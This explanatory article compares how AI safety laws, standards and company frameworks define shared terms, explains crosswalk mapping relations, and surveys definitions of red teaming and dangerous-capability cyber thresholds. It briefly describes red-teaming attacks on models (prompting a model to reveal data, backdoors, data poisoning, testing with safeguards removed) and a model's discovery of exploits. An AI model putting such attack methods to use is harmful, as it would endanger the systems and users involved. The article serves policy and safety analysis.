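# Shared words, different meanings: how AI safety frameworks use the same terms, and what medical code mapping shows about translating between them

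## What it means to map one framework onto another

Companies, legislatures and standards bodies have all written rules for handling the risks of advanced AI, and they use many of the same terms, but not always with the same meanings. In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of California's law on the most advanced AI models, "catastrophic risk" covers certain risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety policy of the company that makes the Claude models, uses the same term, but a footnote gives it the "plain meaning" of the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats. The footnote also states that the policy does not adopt any statutory definition, and it mentions SB 53 by name.

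Anyone who has to satisfy or compare two documents that share a term needs to know how its meanings in them relate. Mapping means working out that relationship, term by term or clause by clause, and recording it. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains how to do this for cybersecurity and privacy documents. It starts from the questions that lead people to use a mapping. They want to know how far conforming to one standard helps an organization conform to another, and which parts of the second the first leaves out.

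The alternative to mapping terms is to harmonize them, and people will keep mapping until that happens. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. Its list of priority areas includes harmonized terminology, but not among the ten ranked highest for importance.

### Who writes the documents, and what force they have

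In AI safety, "framework" can mean any document that sets out how to manage AI risk. Four common kinds are company safety frameworks, laws, codes of practice and technical standards.

A company safety framework is a policy that a developer writes for itself. It usually includes capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company plans stronger safeguards. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) counted at least 12 companies with such a framework by November 2025, and noted that the frameworks vary in scope and detail and that many of the measures are voluntary. The most important ones to compare are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These documents can change quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026,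 so a table made in March was out of date by April.

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 are laws, so the companies they cover must comply. The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers have further duties if a model carries "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable of these models. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, the date given in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. It requires large developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. A developer that violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

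SB 53 makes a company's promises legally binding only if they appear in the framework the company publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance frameworks. Anyone mapping "Anthropic's framework" onto Californian law therefore has to specify which document they mean. The voluntary policy can still fall under SB 53, because the law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

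Independent experts wrote the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and companies choose whether to sign it. The European Commission says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that companies that sign can show they comply with the AI Act by adhering to the Code. However, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's text in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright another way.

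In its *General FAQ* (2025), the European Commission tells companies that do not sign the Code to explain how their own measures meet the Act's obligations, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis" against the measures in the Code. The regulator is asking for a mapping, and the company that draws it up has an obvious interest in finding matches.

Committees at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) draft technical standards by consensus, and the two bodies often publish jointly. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five company frameworks with these standards and finds that the standards have a more mature vocabulary but are more abstract and slow to change. ISO reviews each standard every five years. ISO 31000 covers risk management in any organization,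 ISO/IEC 23894 applies it to AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages its AI processes overall. A standard is not binding unless a contract or law refers to it. SB 53 gives standards limited force by requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international ones. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is closest to this group. A federal agency wrote it, and its use is voluntary.

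### Crosswalks and the five relations

A crosswalk is a table that pairs the terms or clauses of one framework with those of another. The framework one starts from is the source, and the one it is mapped to is the target. Scarfone and colleagues use "crosswalk" only for tables that pair items without recording how they relate. Others also use it for tables that do record the relation. The wider sense is more convenient here because some published tables record much more than others.

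A mapping that only lists pairs of clauses still saves readers some time by pointing them to passages worth reading. But it doesn't show how the paired clauses relate, which is the main question. If a row pairs clause 4 of one document with clause 9 of another, the two might be equivalent, one might be part of the other, or they might overlap only slightly.

Two circles can show how definitions A and B relate, one containing everything that meets A and the other everything that meets B. The circles can be arranged in five ways.

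| Mapping relation of A to B | The two circles | Is every A a B? | Is every B an A? | NIST's name for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | They coincide | Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Narrower | A lies wholly inside B | Yes | No | Subset of |
| Broader | B lies wholly inside A | No | Yes | Superset of |
| Overlapping | They cross, and each has a part outside the other | No | No | Intersects with |
| No match | They stand apart | No | No | No relationship |

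Two terms from the standards are an example of the "narrower" row. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "risk treatment" in ISO 31000 from "risk reduction" in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to writing safety into standards. Reduction is narrower because it is only one way of treating a risk. Treatment also includes accepting the risk or transferring it to somebody else, for example by buying insurance, and neither of those makes the harm smaller.

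"Overlapping" is the least helpful of the relations that assert a connection, because it means that some cases fall under both definitions without identifying which ones. For that reason Scarfone and colleagues, who describe how to convert mappings from one style to another automatically, exclude overlaps from the automatic conversion, so an expert has to re-examine those pairs. Conversion in the other direction is easy, since deleting the column that records the relation turns any careful mapping into a bare list of pairs. Readers then can't tell which rows used to read "narrower" and which used to read "exact".

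### Why direction matters

If A is narrower than B, every A is a B, but a B is not necessarily an A. This is obvious when stated directly, but much easier to get wrong when a table lists A and B in two columns with a line between them.

SB 53 has two different definitions of "critical safety incident". The first determines what developers must report to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. It includes unauthorized access to or modification of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that shape the model's output) if death or bodily injury results. The second definition, in the act's whistleblower provisions, helps determine which employees are protected. Its corresponding clause also covers property damage and applies to all foundation models (broadly, models that suit a wide range of tasks), not only frontier models. Frontier models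 are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

Every incident that meets the reporting definition therefore meets the whistleblower definition too, but the reverse isn't true, even though both define the same term in the same statute. If an intruder alters a frontier model's weights and the altered model destroys ten million dollars' worth of property without hurting anyone, that is a critical safety incident under the whistleblower provisions. It isn't one under the reporting provisions unless another clause covers it, so the developer may have nothing to report.

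The direction of a mapping can also reverse between a term and the duty that depends on it. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept certain federal rules in place of the state's incident reporting, provided they are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. Other things equal, a stricter reporting rule has a broader definition of an incident, since more events trigger it. If the federal definition included everything in California's, a developer that reported every federal incident would also report every event California's definition covers. If the federal definition were narrower, the developer could report every federal incident on time and still omit some of those events. A crosswalk that recorded only "critical safety incident: see federal rule" would not distinguish the two cases.

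Scarfone and colleagues advise people who plan to map only from A to B to go through the pairs from B to A as well, because this sometimes reveals relationships they had missed.

### When both sides use the same word

A false match is a pair of terms that someone records or treats as equivalent even though their definitions cover different things. It can occur between any two terms, but it is hardest to spot when the terms are identical.

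NIST's method helps to explain why. The mapper must state whether two items are being matched on their wording, their meaning, or the results of carrying them out. These grounds can give different answers for the same pair. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has a clause on managing the identities and credentials of "devices, users and processes", and its Privacy Framework has an almost identical clause about "individuals, processes, and devices". The clauses only overlap in wording, but they are equal in meaning if the "users" in one are the same people as the "individuals" in the other. NIST's published mapping records them as equal. Because the words differed, the mapper had to consider whether they referred to the same people. If both clauses had said "users", the wording would have matched perfectly, and nothing in the text would have prompted anyone to check who the users were.

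ISO 31000 uses the term risk management "framework" for what some other standards call a risk management "system", as Ziosi and colleagues point out in their 2025 memo. A mapper has to read both passages to see that the two terms have similar meanings. "Risk" is the opposite case, where the same word has different definitions. According to Ziosi and colleagues' 2026 paper, ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities, while ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it in terms of the probability and severity of harm to people. The chance that a product will sell far better than planned is therefore a risk under ISO 31000 but not under Guide 51, because it harms nobody. A mapper could easily match the two "risk" entries by name, without opening either document, and miss this difference.

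A word shared by two documents often has the same meaning in both, because drafters read one another's work. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research institute, credits company frameworks with serving as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. So it is sensible to start by assuming that the meanings match. But drafters who borrow a term can change its definition to suit a statute, and people stop checking an assumption that is usually right. A second reviewer offers little protection, because the identical wording will reassure them too.

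### What one can measure about a mapping

Judging how good a crosswalk is involves four separate questions, and a table can do well on one and badly on another.

*Coverage* is the share of the source's terms for which the table lists a counterpart in the target. It is the easiest measure to count and also the easiest to inflate, because a mapper can raise it by accepting weaker pairs. Low coverage isn't necessarily a fault. Scarfone and colleagues advise against exhaustive mapping in most cases and prefer that mappers record only the strongest direct relationships.

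*Correctness* is the share of recorded pairs whose stated relation is the true one. Measuring it requires answers from outside the mapping to compare against.

*Agreement between mappers* is how often people who map the same material independently reach the same result. The raw percentage flatters them, since two people who both answer "exact" most of the time will often coincide by luck. A common correction is the statistic kappa:

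κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Say two mappers each label 80 of 100 pairs "exact" and the other 20 "not exact", and that they agree on 80 pairs. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or roughly 0.38, which is modest despite the 80 percent agreement. Even high agreement would not show that the mappings are correct, because two mappers who both trust a shared word will agree on the same false match.

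*Effect on later use* is how a decision or a count changes when someone relies on the mapping instead of the original. An error in a row that nobody consults has no effect, but one in the row that determines whether a company must report an incident could matter a great deal, even if the rest of the table is correct.

NIST's guidance offers advice, such as having other experts review a sample of the mapping to limit individual bias, but no counts of how often mappings go wrong. Such counts exist in medicine, where hospitals and health agencies have spent decades translating between code systems. These include the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), used for billing and statistics, and SNOMED CT, a more detailed vocabulary for patient records. Hospitals and agencies have had strong reasons to check the mappings, because payments and disease statistics depend on them, and they can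 check them against patient records. A researcher can use the mapping to convert the old code in a patient's record into a new one, then ask a trained coder to read the record and assign a code in the new system directly. If the two codes differ, either the mapping or the coder has made a mistake, and the researcher can consult the record to find out which.

AI frameworks have nothing comparable yet. The nearest equivalent would be a large file of incidents that assessors had classified separately under each framework. California is starting to collect incident reports, but SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized, aggregated information each year, starting in January 2027.

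## Red teaming

Red teaming generally means looking for weaknesses in something by acting as an opponent. The term appears in government orders, technical standards, company announcements and the documentation that the EU AI Act requires. Their definitions differ on nearly every practical point, including whether anyone has to act as an opponent.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency began using red teams to assess the security of classified systems.

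From there the practice spread through computer security, where it is now mature and well understood, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025). People with hacking skills try to get into a particular building or network as a real attacker would.

A different kind of red teaming, which involves no break-in, developed in the US Army after the intelligence failures of the early 2000s. A school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions behind a plan and consider alternatives. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes the older practice as uncovering problems "in a plan, organization, or technical system", which covers both kinds.

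AI developers borrowed the term from computer security, but much of what they do under that name is different. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a competition at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of people signed up to test eight large language models. In the challenges described in an earlier CSET article, participants typed prompts to try to make a model, for example, confidently give a wrong answer to a math problem or reveal a (fake) credit card number. They didn't have to break into a computer. The article criticizes this as closer to stress-testing software than to security red teaming. This kind of testing also leaves out model theft and any AI system that doesn't take written instructions.

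### The definitions

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the best-known official definition of AI red-teaming: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in AI systems, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. Under this definition, dedicated red teams "most often" do the testing, using adversarial methods to look for flaws such as harmful or discriminatory output, unforeseen behavior, limitations and the potential for misuse. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but other documents still use its wording.

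NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, repeats most of this and adds inaccurate output to the examples. It classifies red teaming as "structured public feedback", along with focus groups and field tests. The testers can be members of the public, specialists, a mix of both, or people working with a generative model. According to the profile, red teaming can also stress-test safeguards and can take place before or after release.

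NIST also has a much narrower definition. The glossary of NIST AI 700-2 describes red teaming as a level of testing in which human testers use adversarial prompts or put an application under stress to check whether it keeps to its guardrails. A separate entry, "model testing", covers measuring an application's capabilities with a fixed set of prompts. Finding out what a system can do is therefore not red teaming in AI 700-2, though it might be in the generative AI profile.

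European law mostly uses the term "adversarial testing" instead of "red teaming". Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Recital 114 (European Commission online edition) allows internal testing or independent external testing. The technical documentation that providers must keep under Annex XI (artificialintelligenceact.eu copy) includes, where applicable, a detailed description of measures for "adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)". The Act defines neither term. The Code of Practice lists red teaming as one of several model evaluation methods, alongside benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people with harmful tasks.

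A technical standard may eventually supply a shared definition. ISO/IEC is working on TS 42119-7, a specification devoted to red teaming. It is meant to cover all types of AI system and to include definitions, ways of identifying "attack vectors", methods for planning and carrying out an assessment, and procedures for reporting the findings. ISO/IEC registered the project on April 15, 2025 at stage 20.00, meaning the responsible committee had added it to its work program. In August 2026, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, the project's page at the German standards body DIN, still listed it as an approved work item ("AWI"), so companies can't yet claim to have followed it.

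Part 8 of the same series, on text-to-text systems, uses the term more narrowly. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the British standards body's page for the proposal, limits red teaming to attacks through prompts. It excludes model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's output, and data poisoning, which corrupts the data before training, on the grounds that governments and industry mainly test through prompts today. ISO lists Part 8 at stage 20.00 as well, so the committee still has time to reconcile the two parts. If it doesn't, a test could cover everything Part 8 means by red teaming and still leave out attacks that belong in a Part 7 assessment.

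Companies have used "red teaming" for a wide range of work. In 2023 Google's published approach included attempts to steal a model and to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model behave in a certain way. NVIDIA's approach covered the whole development process and included tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined failure. CSET contrasts these approaches with the publicity around OpenAI's GPT-4, which linked expert "red teams" with prompting. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) announced Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which brings universities, researchers and regional experts into the company's testing. Its aims include safety research and better security testing.

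### Comparing them point by point

The table compares the wording of the definitions and of the two ISO/IEC drafts' published scopes. A dash means the wording does not settle the point.

| Definition | Object of the test | Testers | Simulated adversary | Aim | Safeguards | Finished when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security, as CSET describes it | A building, computer or network | People with hacking skills | Yes | Security flaws | On | – |
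| White House order, 2023 | AI system | Usually a dedicated red team | Usual but not required | Any flaw, including harmful output and potential for misuse | – | – |
| NIST generative AI profile | Model or system | Public, specialists, both, or people with AI | Not required | Inaccurate, harmful or discriminatory output and other flaws | On if the test is of the safeguards | – |
| NIST AI 700-2 | Application | People | Adversarial prompts or other stress | Whether guardrails hold | On | – |
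| EU AI Act | Model | The provider or independent outsiders | "Adversarial", not defined | Systemic risks | – | The provider has documented the tests |
| ISO/IEC Part 7 draft | Any AI system | – | Implied by "attack vectors" | – | – | The testers have reported their findings |
| BSI page on the Part 8 draft | Text-to-text system | People or models | Yes, through prompts | Vulnerabilities, bias and potential for misuse | – | – |

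None of the seven definitions covers testing an organization or a plan, although the older military practice did. The definitions also differ in their aims, which affects the choice of testers. Testers need to know about networks to find security flaws, and about the people a model might affect to find discriminatory output. Another possible aim is to learn whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as real competence in designing a pathogen. Only the European definition clearly implies this aim, through its mention of systemic risk, although the White House definition leaves room for it under misuse.

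Whether "red teaming" is broader or narrower than "adversarial testing" also depends on the document. In Annex XI, red teaming is an example of adversarial testing, so it is the narrower term. Under the White House definition, red teaming is the broader term, because it usually uses adversarial methods but doesn't have to. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out at the time that the order's definition doesn't necessarily require adversarial attacks.

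A crosswalk that recorded NIST's "AI red-teaming" and the EU's "adversarial testing" as equivalent would therefore contain a false match. A provider that has done structured adversarial testing for Article 55 has almost certainly done red teaming as NIST's profile uses the term, but the reverse doesn't hold. If a company asks 300 ordinary users to try its chatbot and note every wrong answer, that can count as red teaming under the profile, but it would be a stretch to call it adversarial testing because the users weren't trying to defeat the system.

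Four of the seven wordings leave open whether the safeguards are on, which may matter most for interpreting a result. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and often add filters as well. Testing with these safeguards on shows how well they hold, while testing with them off shows what the model could do for somebody who got past or removed them. A model that refuses all of 500 dangerous requests might be unable to fulfil any of them, or able to fulfil every one. CSET suggests that exercises meant to test guardrails should perhaps always include an unguarded version of the model for comparison.

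No definition specifies how much red teaming is enough either, so three people working for an afternoon and fifty people working for six months could both qualify. The proposal for Part 8 deliberately sets no figures, such as a minimum number of prompts.

Sources also differ on whether red teaming includes fixing the flaws it finds. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a software security organization, sets out eight phases, the last of which is remediation. CSET says that red teaming "does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it".

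### What practitioners agree on

In December 2024 CSET held a workshop on AI testing for people from universities, government and companies. Participants generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods, though some red-teamers and researchers argue that the term now covers safety testing in which nobody imitates an attacker. CSET's summary of the discussion includes no vote or head count, so it is better evidence of which points were in dispute than of how many people held each view.

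Participants also acknowledged that there were no best practices for red teaming or adversarial testing. The meaning of "breaking" a model was unsettled. In a network intrusion, the attacker either gets in or doesn't, but a chatbot's answer can be slightly misleading, or harmful only to some readers, and someone has to decide whether that counts as a failure.

CSET found the line between red teaming and capability elicitation especially unclear. Capability elicitation means testing a system to learn what it can do, and people often use the two terms interchangeably. The confusion matters because the two kinds of test can call for opposite reactions to the same event. Suppose a tester gets a model to write working malicious code. In a test of safeguards, this is a failure the developer may be able to repair, but in a test of ability it is a finding about the model itself that remains true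 after the repair. Anyone deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold needs that finding about ability.

Participants from every background wanted companies to be more open about their testing. Outsiders can't compare red-teaming exercises without published details, and CSET would like them to be able to tell whether testers red-teamed one system better than another.

### Has the practice narrowed?

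Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has lost most of what made the older practice useful. They see red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that should start before anyone builds anything. The red team would first ask whether the problem needs AI at all, who wants the project and why, and what new problems it might create. They divide the work into system-level red teaming, which follows a project through seven stages from inception to retirement, and model-level red teaming, which is roughly what AI companies do now. A company that tests only the finished model has already made most of the decisions a system-level team would have questioned.

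CSET's workshop supports part of this. Most red-teaming exercises examine a model in isolation, but the harm a model can do often depends on its surroundings. How much a language model helps someone attack a network depends partly on that network, so testing the model alone can't reveal it. An app that passes data between a model and a search engine can fail in ways that neither would alone.

The historical part of the argument is weaker. The early examples that Majumdar and colleagues give are war games in which one side played the enemy, and they say the Fort Leavenworth school turned this ad hoc practice into a systematic method of critical analysis only much later. A war game does test a whole plan rather than a single weapon, which supports their case. But imitating an attacker is at least as old a part of red teaming as questioning assumptions, so AI companies haven't simply abandoned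 the original meaning. In practice, including the question of whether a project should exist would also make red teaming hard to distinguish from good management, and make claims to have done it even harder to check.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy found the White House definition *broader* than security usage. Both this finding and the complaint about narrowing are right, because AI red teaming looks for more kinds of flaw than computer security does, such as bias and false statements, but usually examines less of the system, with fewer methods. In mapping terms, the two meanings overlap. A break-in at a data center fits only the security meaning, and a search for biased answers fits only the AI meaning. An attempt to trick a chatbot into revealing a customer's data could fit both.

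### "The model was red-teamed before release"

Suppose a company publishes this sentence about a new chatbot. The sentence doesn't name the testers, and what else a reader can infer from it depends on which definition of red teaming the company meant.

Red teaming in the computer-security sense means that skilled attackers tried to break into a system, such as the servers that hold the model's weights. It doesn't mean that anyone also asked the chatbot for help with a weapon. The servers could be well defended even if the chatbot answered every such request.

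If the company was following NIST's generative AI profile, the reader can infer little more than that there was an organized search for flaws. The testers may have been several hundred members of the public looking for wrong or offensive answers. The reader can't assume that a biologist took part or that anyone tried to get around the safeguards.

Under the definition in NIST AI 700-2, the reader can conclude more specifically that people tried to push an application past its guardrails. The reader learns little about the same model without those guardrails. The result also doesn't carry over to other products built on the model, because their guardrails may differ. Strictly, the company should have written that it red-teamed the chatbot, not the model.

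If "red teaming" has the system-level meaning that Majumdar and colleagues propose, the reader may infer that people questioned the project's purpose and design while the company could still change them. Of the four meanings, this one could describe the most valuable work for preventing a bad product. But the reader couldn't infer that anyone had attacked the finished model, which most readers would probably assume.

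Whichever definition the company used, readers can't infer from the sentence that the testers found nothing serious, that the company fixed what they found, that it released the same version they tested, or that the model is safe. According to CSET, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does. An exercise shows how one version of a model responded to certain people at a certain time, and a different team might have found more.

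### A loose term for a young practice

There is a reasonable case for leaving the term loose. CSET expects some ambiguity while the practice is still developing, since words borrowed from computer security don't fit AI perfectly. NIST calls red teaming "an evolving practice". If lawmakers had adopted the DEF CON version as their definition in 2023, it would have fitted badly with AI agents, which carry out tasks using other software and are covered in OWASP's 2026 manual. Testers also have good reasons to look for different problems. A company selling a chatbot may worry mainly about false or prohibited content, while a national security agency may care only about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

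This works well enough when "red teaming" names a field, but less well when the term, or a near-synonym, determines what a company must do. In its article on the DEF CON competition, CSET warned regulators that a testing requirement without a common definition of red teaming would probably be "wide open for interpretation". Companies that can choose the interpretation have a financial reason to choose one that costs less to meet.

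Article 55 is a current example because it imposes a binding duty without defining the central term. Other parts of the article partly make up for this. The provider has to use standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and the testing has to aim at systemic risks, so an afternoon spent getting a chatbot to produce rude language shouldn't be enough. Annex XI also requires a detailed description of the measures, which lets the regulator check what the provider did, whatever the provider calls it. But the ISO/IEC specification that could supply a standard protocol for red teaming is unfinished, and the documentation is for regulators, so the public may see only a sentence like the one about the chatbot.

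In the United States, less depends on how red teaming is defined, because the current arrangement is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the framework under a later order, Executive Order 14409, and notes that companies that join may face more probing questions about their red-teaming results. If one company answers with a report on attempted network intrusions and another with a log of prompts, officials will have two sets of "red-teaming results" that they can't compare. They could avoid this by asking which version of the system the company tested, who tested it, what the testers were trying to achieve and whether the safeguards were on. A legal duty could specify the same details, which would make the definition of red teaming much less important.

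## Dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is, roughly, an AI model's ability to do something that could contribute to very serious harm, such as break into well-defended computer networks or help somebody make a biological weapon. Most capability thresholds in company safety frameworks concern abilities of this kind.

"Dangerous capability" has at least three meanings. It can mean what a model can do, such as complete a simulated attack in a laboratory. It can mean uplift, the ability to cause harm that a person gains from the model compared with a stated baseline. Or it can mean the expected harm, which also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how much damage each would do.

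A model that writes flawless fraudulent emails has that ability no matter who uses it. It gives almost no uplift to a professional fraudster who already writes well, but a lot to one who doesn't speak the victims' language. The amount of extra fraud depends on how many such people can access the model and how often banks stop the payments.

### Similar headings, different contents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the parts that company policies share in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's count for twelve policies as of December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and nine specified how often to evaluate models. Eight had conditions for halting development, and all twelve had some accountability mechanism.

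These numbers count every policy that has capability thresholds, wherever the thresholds are set. Two policies would both count even if one required stronger safeguards when a model can help a beginner carry out an attack, and the other only when a model can carry out an attack alone. The companies may therefore not be close to a common standard, and METR cautions that each policy "reflects a distinct approach to AI risk management".

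*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Low scores are not surprising, since those industries have had decades of practice. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. These findings matter more for mapping than the overall scores do, because if neither of two documents gives a measure for "severe", a mapper can't tell whether the word means the same thing in both.

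### Cyber attack, company by company

Anterola and colleagues collected the cyber thresholds of three leading companies. The table paraphrases them and gives the date of each version.

| Company and version | Level | What a model must do or cause | Kind of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Ability |
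| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal | Ability |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Single level | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Uplift and expected harm |
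| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | – | – |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimize the associated risks before it deploys a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, the company also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated and destructive cyber attacks as a concern, but stated that the exact threshold and the corresponding safeguards were not yet clear. Version 3.0 dropped the category without settling either. Anthropic still tests its models for cyber abilities, but under version 3.0 no test result commits it to a particular safeguard.

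Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High level and DeepMind's single level describe roughly the same harm, which makes a common threshold for that harm realistic. They also find that a model can meet OpenAI's High level without triggering DeepMind's. OpenAI's evaluators can decide from a model's test results, while DeepMind's must also estimate who would use the model, what those people could do without generative AI, and how much damage would follow. This finding comes from comparing the definitions, and the paper reports no model on which the two companies reached opposite verdicts.

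A different mismatch occurred in April 2026. OpenAI classified its GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and set up a trusted access program. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, completing the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still choose to restrict the model, but it had published no commitment on cyber attacks that outsiders could hold it to.

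### When a capability test and a harm test disagree

To translate between the two kinds of threshold, Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm from each type of attack in a year:

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm a model adds is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, summed over all types of attack.

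The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model crosses a capability threshold if it can complete a simulated network attack, and a harm threshold if it adds more than $500 million of expected harm a year. Without the model, criminals attack company networks 1,000 times a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $2 million.

| Situation | Attempts (N) | Success (P) | Harm per success (h) | Expected harm | Added by the model |
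|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1,000 | 5% | $2 million | $100 million | – |
| Developer gives access to vetted users only | 1,020 | 5% | $2 million | $102 million | $2 million |
| Developer releases the model to everyone | 4,000 | 20% | $2 million | $1.6 billion | $1.5 billion |

The model can complete the simulated attack, so it crosses the capability threshold no matter how the developer releases it. It crosses the harm threshold only if everyone can use it.

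The opposite disagreement is also possible. Suppose another model fails the simulated attack every time but writes very convincing fraudulent emails. Suppose also that criminals send 10 million such emails a year and gain $10,000 from each success. If the model raises the success rate from 1% to 2%, it adds $1 billion of harm a year without crossing the capability threshold.

The two invented thresholds therefore overlap. DeepMind's level might instead be narrower than OpenAI's High, because it covers only "high impact cyber attacks", which probably excludes the emails, but the wording doesn't settle this.

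Anterola and colleagues represent the effect of release with a multiplier. The multiplier is 1 when the public can use the model through the developer's servers and lower when only approved customers can. It can be higher than 1 if the developer publishes the weights, because people can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. Anyone mapping a harm threshold to a capability threshold has to specify the kind of release, since the mapping can change with it.

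### OpenAI's thresholds after Astra

OpenAI had not placed any model at its Critical cyber level before August 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level for Astra, a model still in development. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with a *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI can therefore release a model it rates Critical, but only after judging its safeguards sufficient, as it did for Astra.

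Applying the definition still took judgment. A model can reach Critical by exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI describes expert-led tests of Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found a way for a web page to run commands on the computer that opened it, and a way for an ordinary user of the operating system to take full control. These are serious results, but the definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

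OpenAI also began changing its rules. On August 18, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond its current Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. On September 28, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, covers safeguards during research, internal use and public release.

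The changes OpenAI announced in August and September concerned safeguards more than definitions. Its September statement of the Critical threshold matches the 2025 wording except that it omits "tool-augmented", and in its plain-language summary OpenAI still assumes that the model has "the right tools and access". The new safeguards do include something that works like another capability threshold, which a mapper who looked only for "High" and "Critical" would miss. OpenAI now requires monitoring of reinforcement learning training, and of evaluations that involve tools, for all models "of Sol capability or higher", Sol being one of its earlier models.

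OpenAI has a second set of cyber levels in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it publishes to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Tier 3 repeats the Critical definition. Tier 2 repeats most of the High definition but adds the condition that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". This makes Tier 2 narrower than High, so a model that removed a bottleneck only for large, well-funded groups could be High without being Tier 2.

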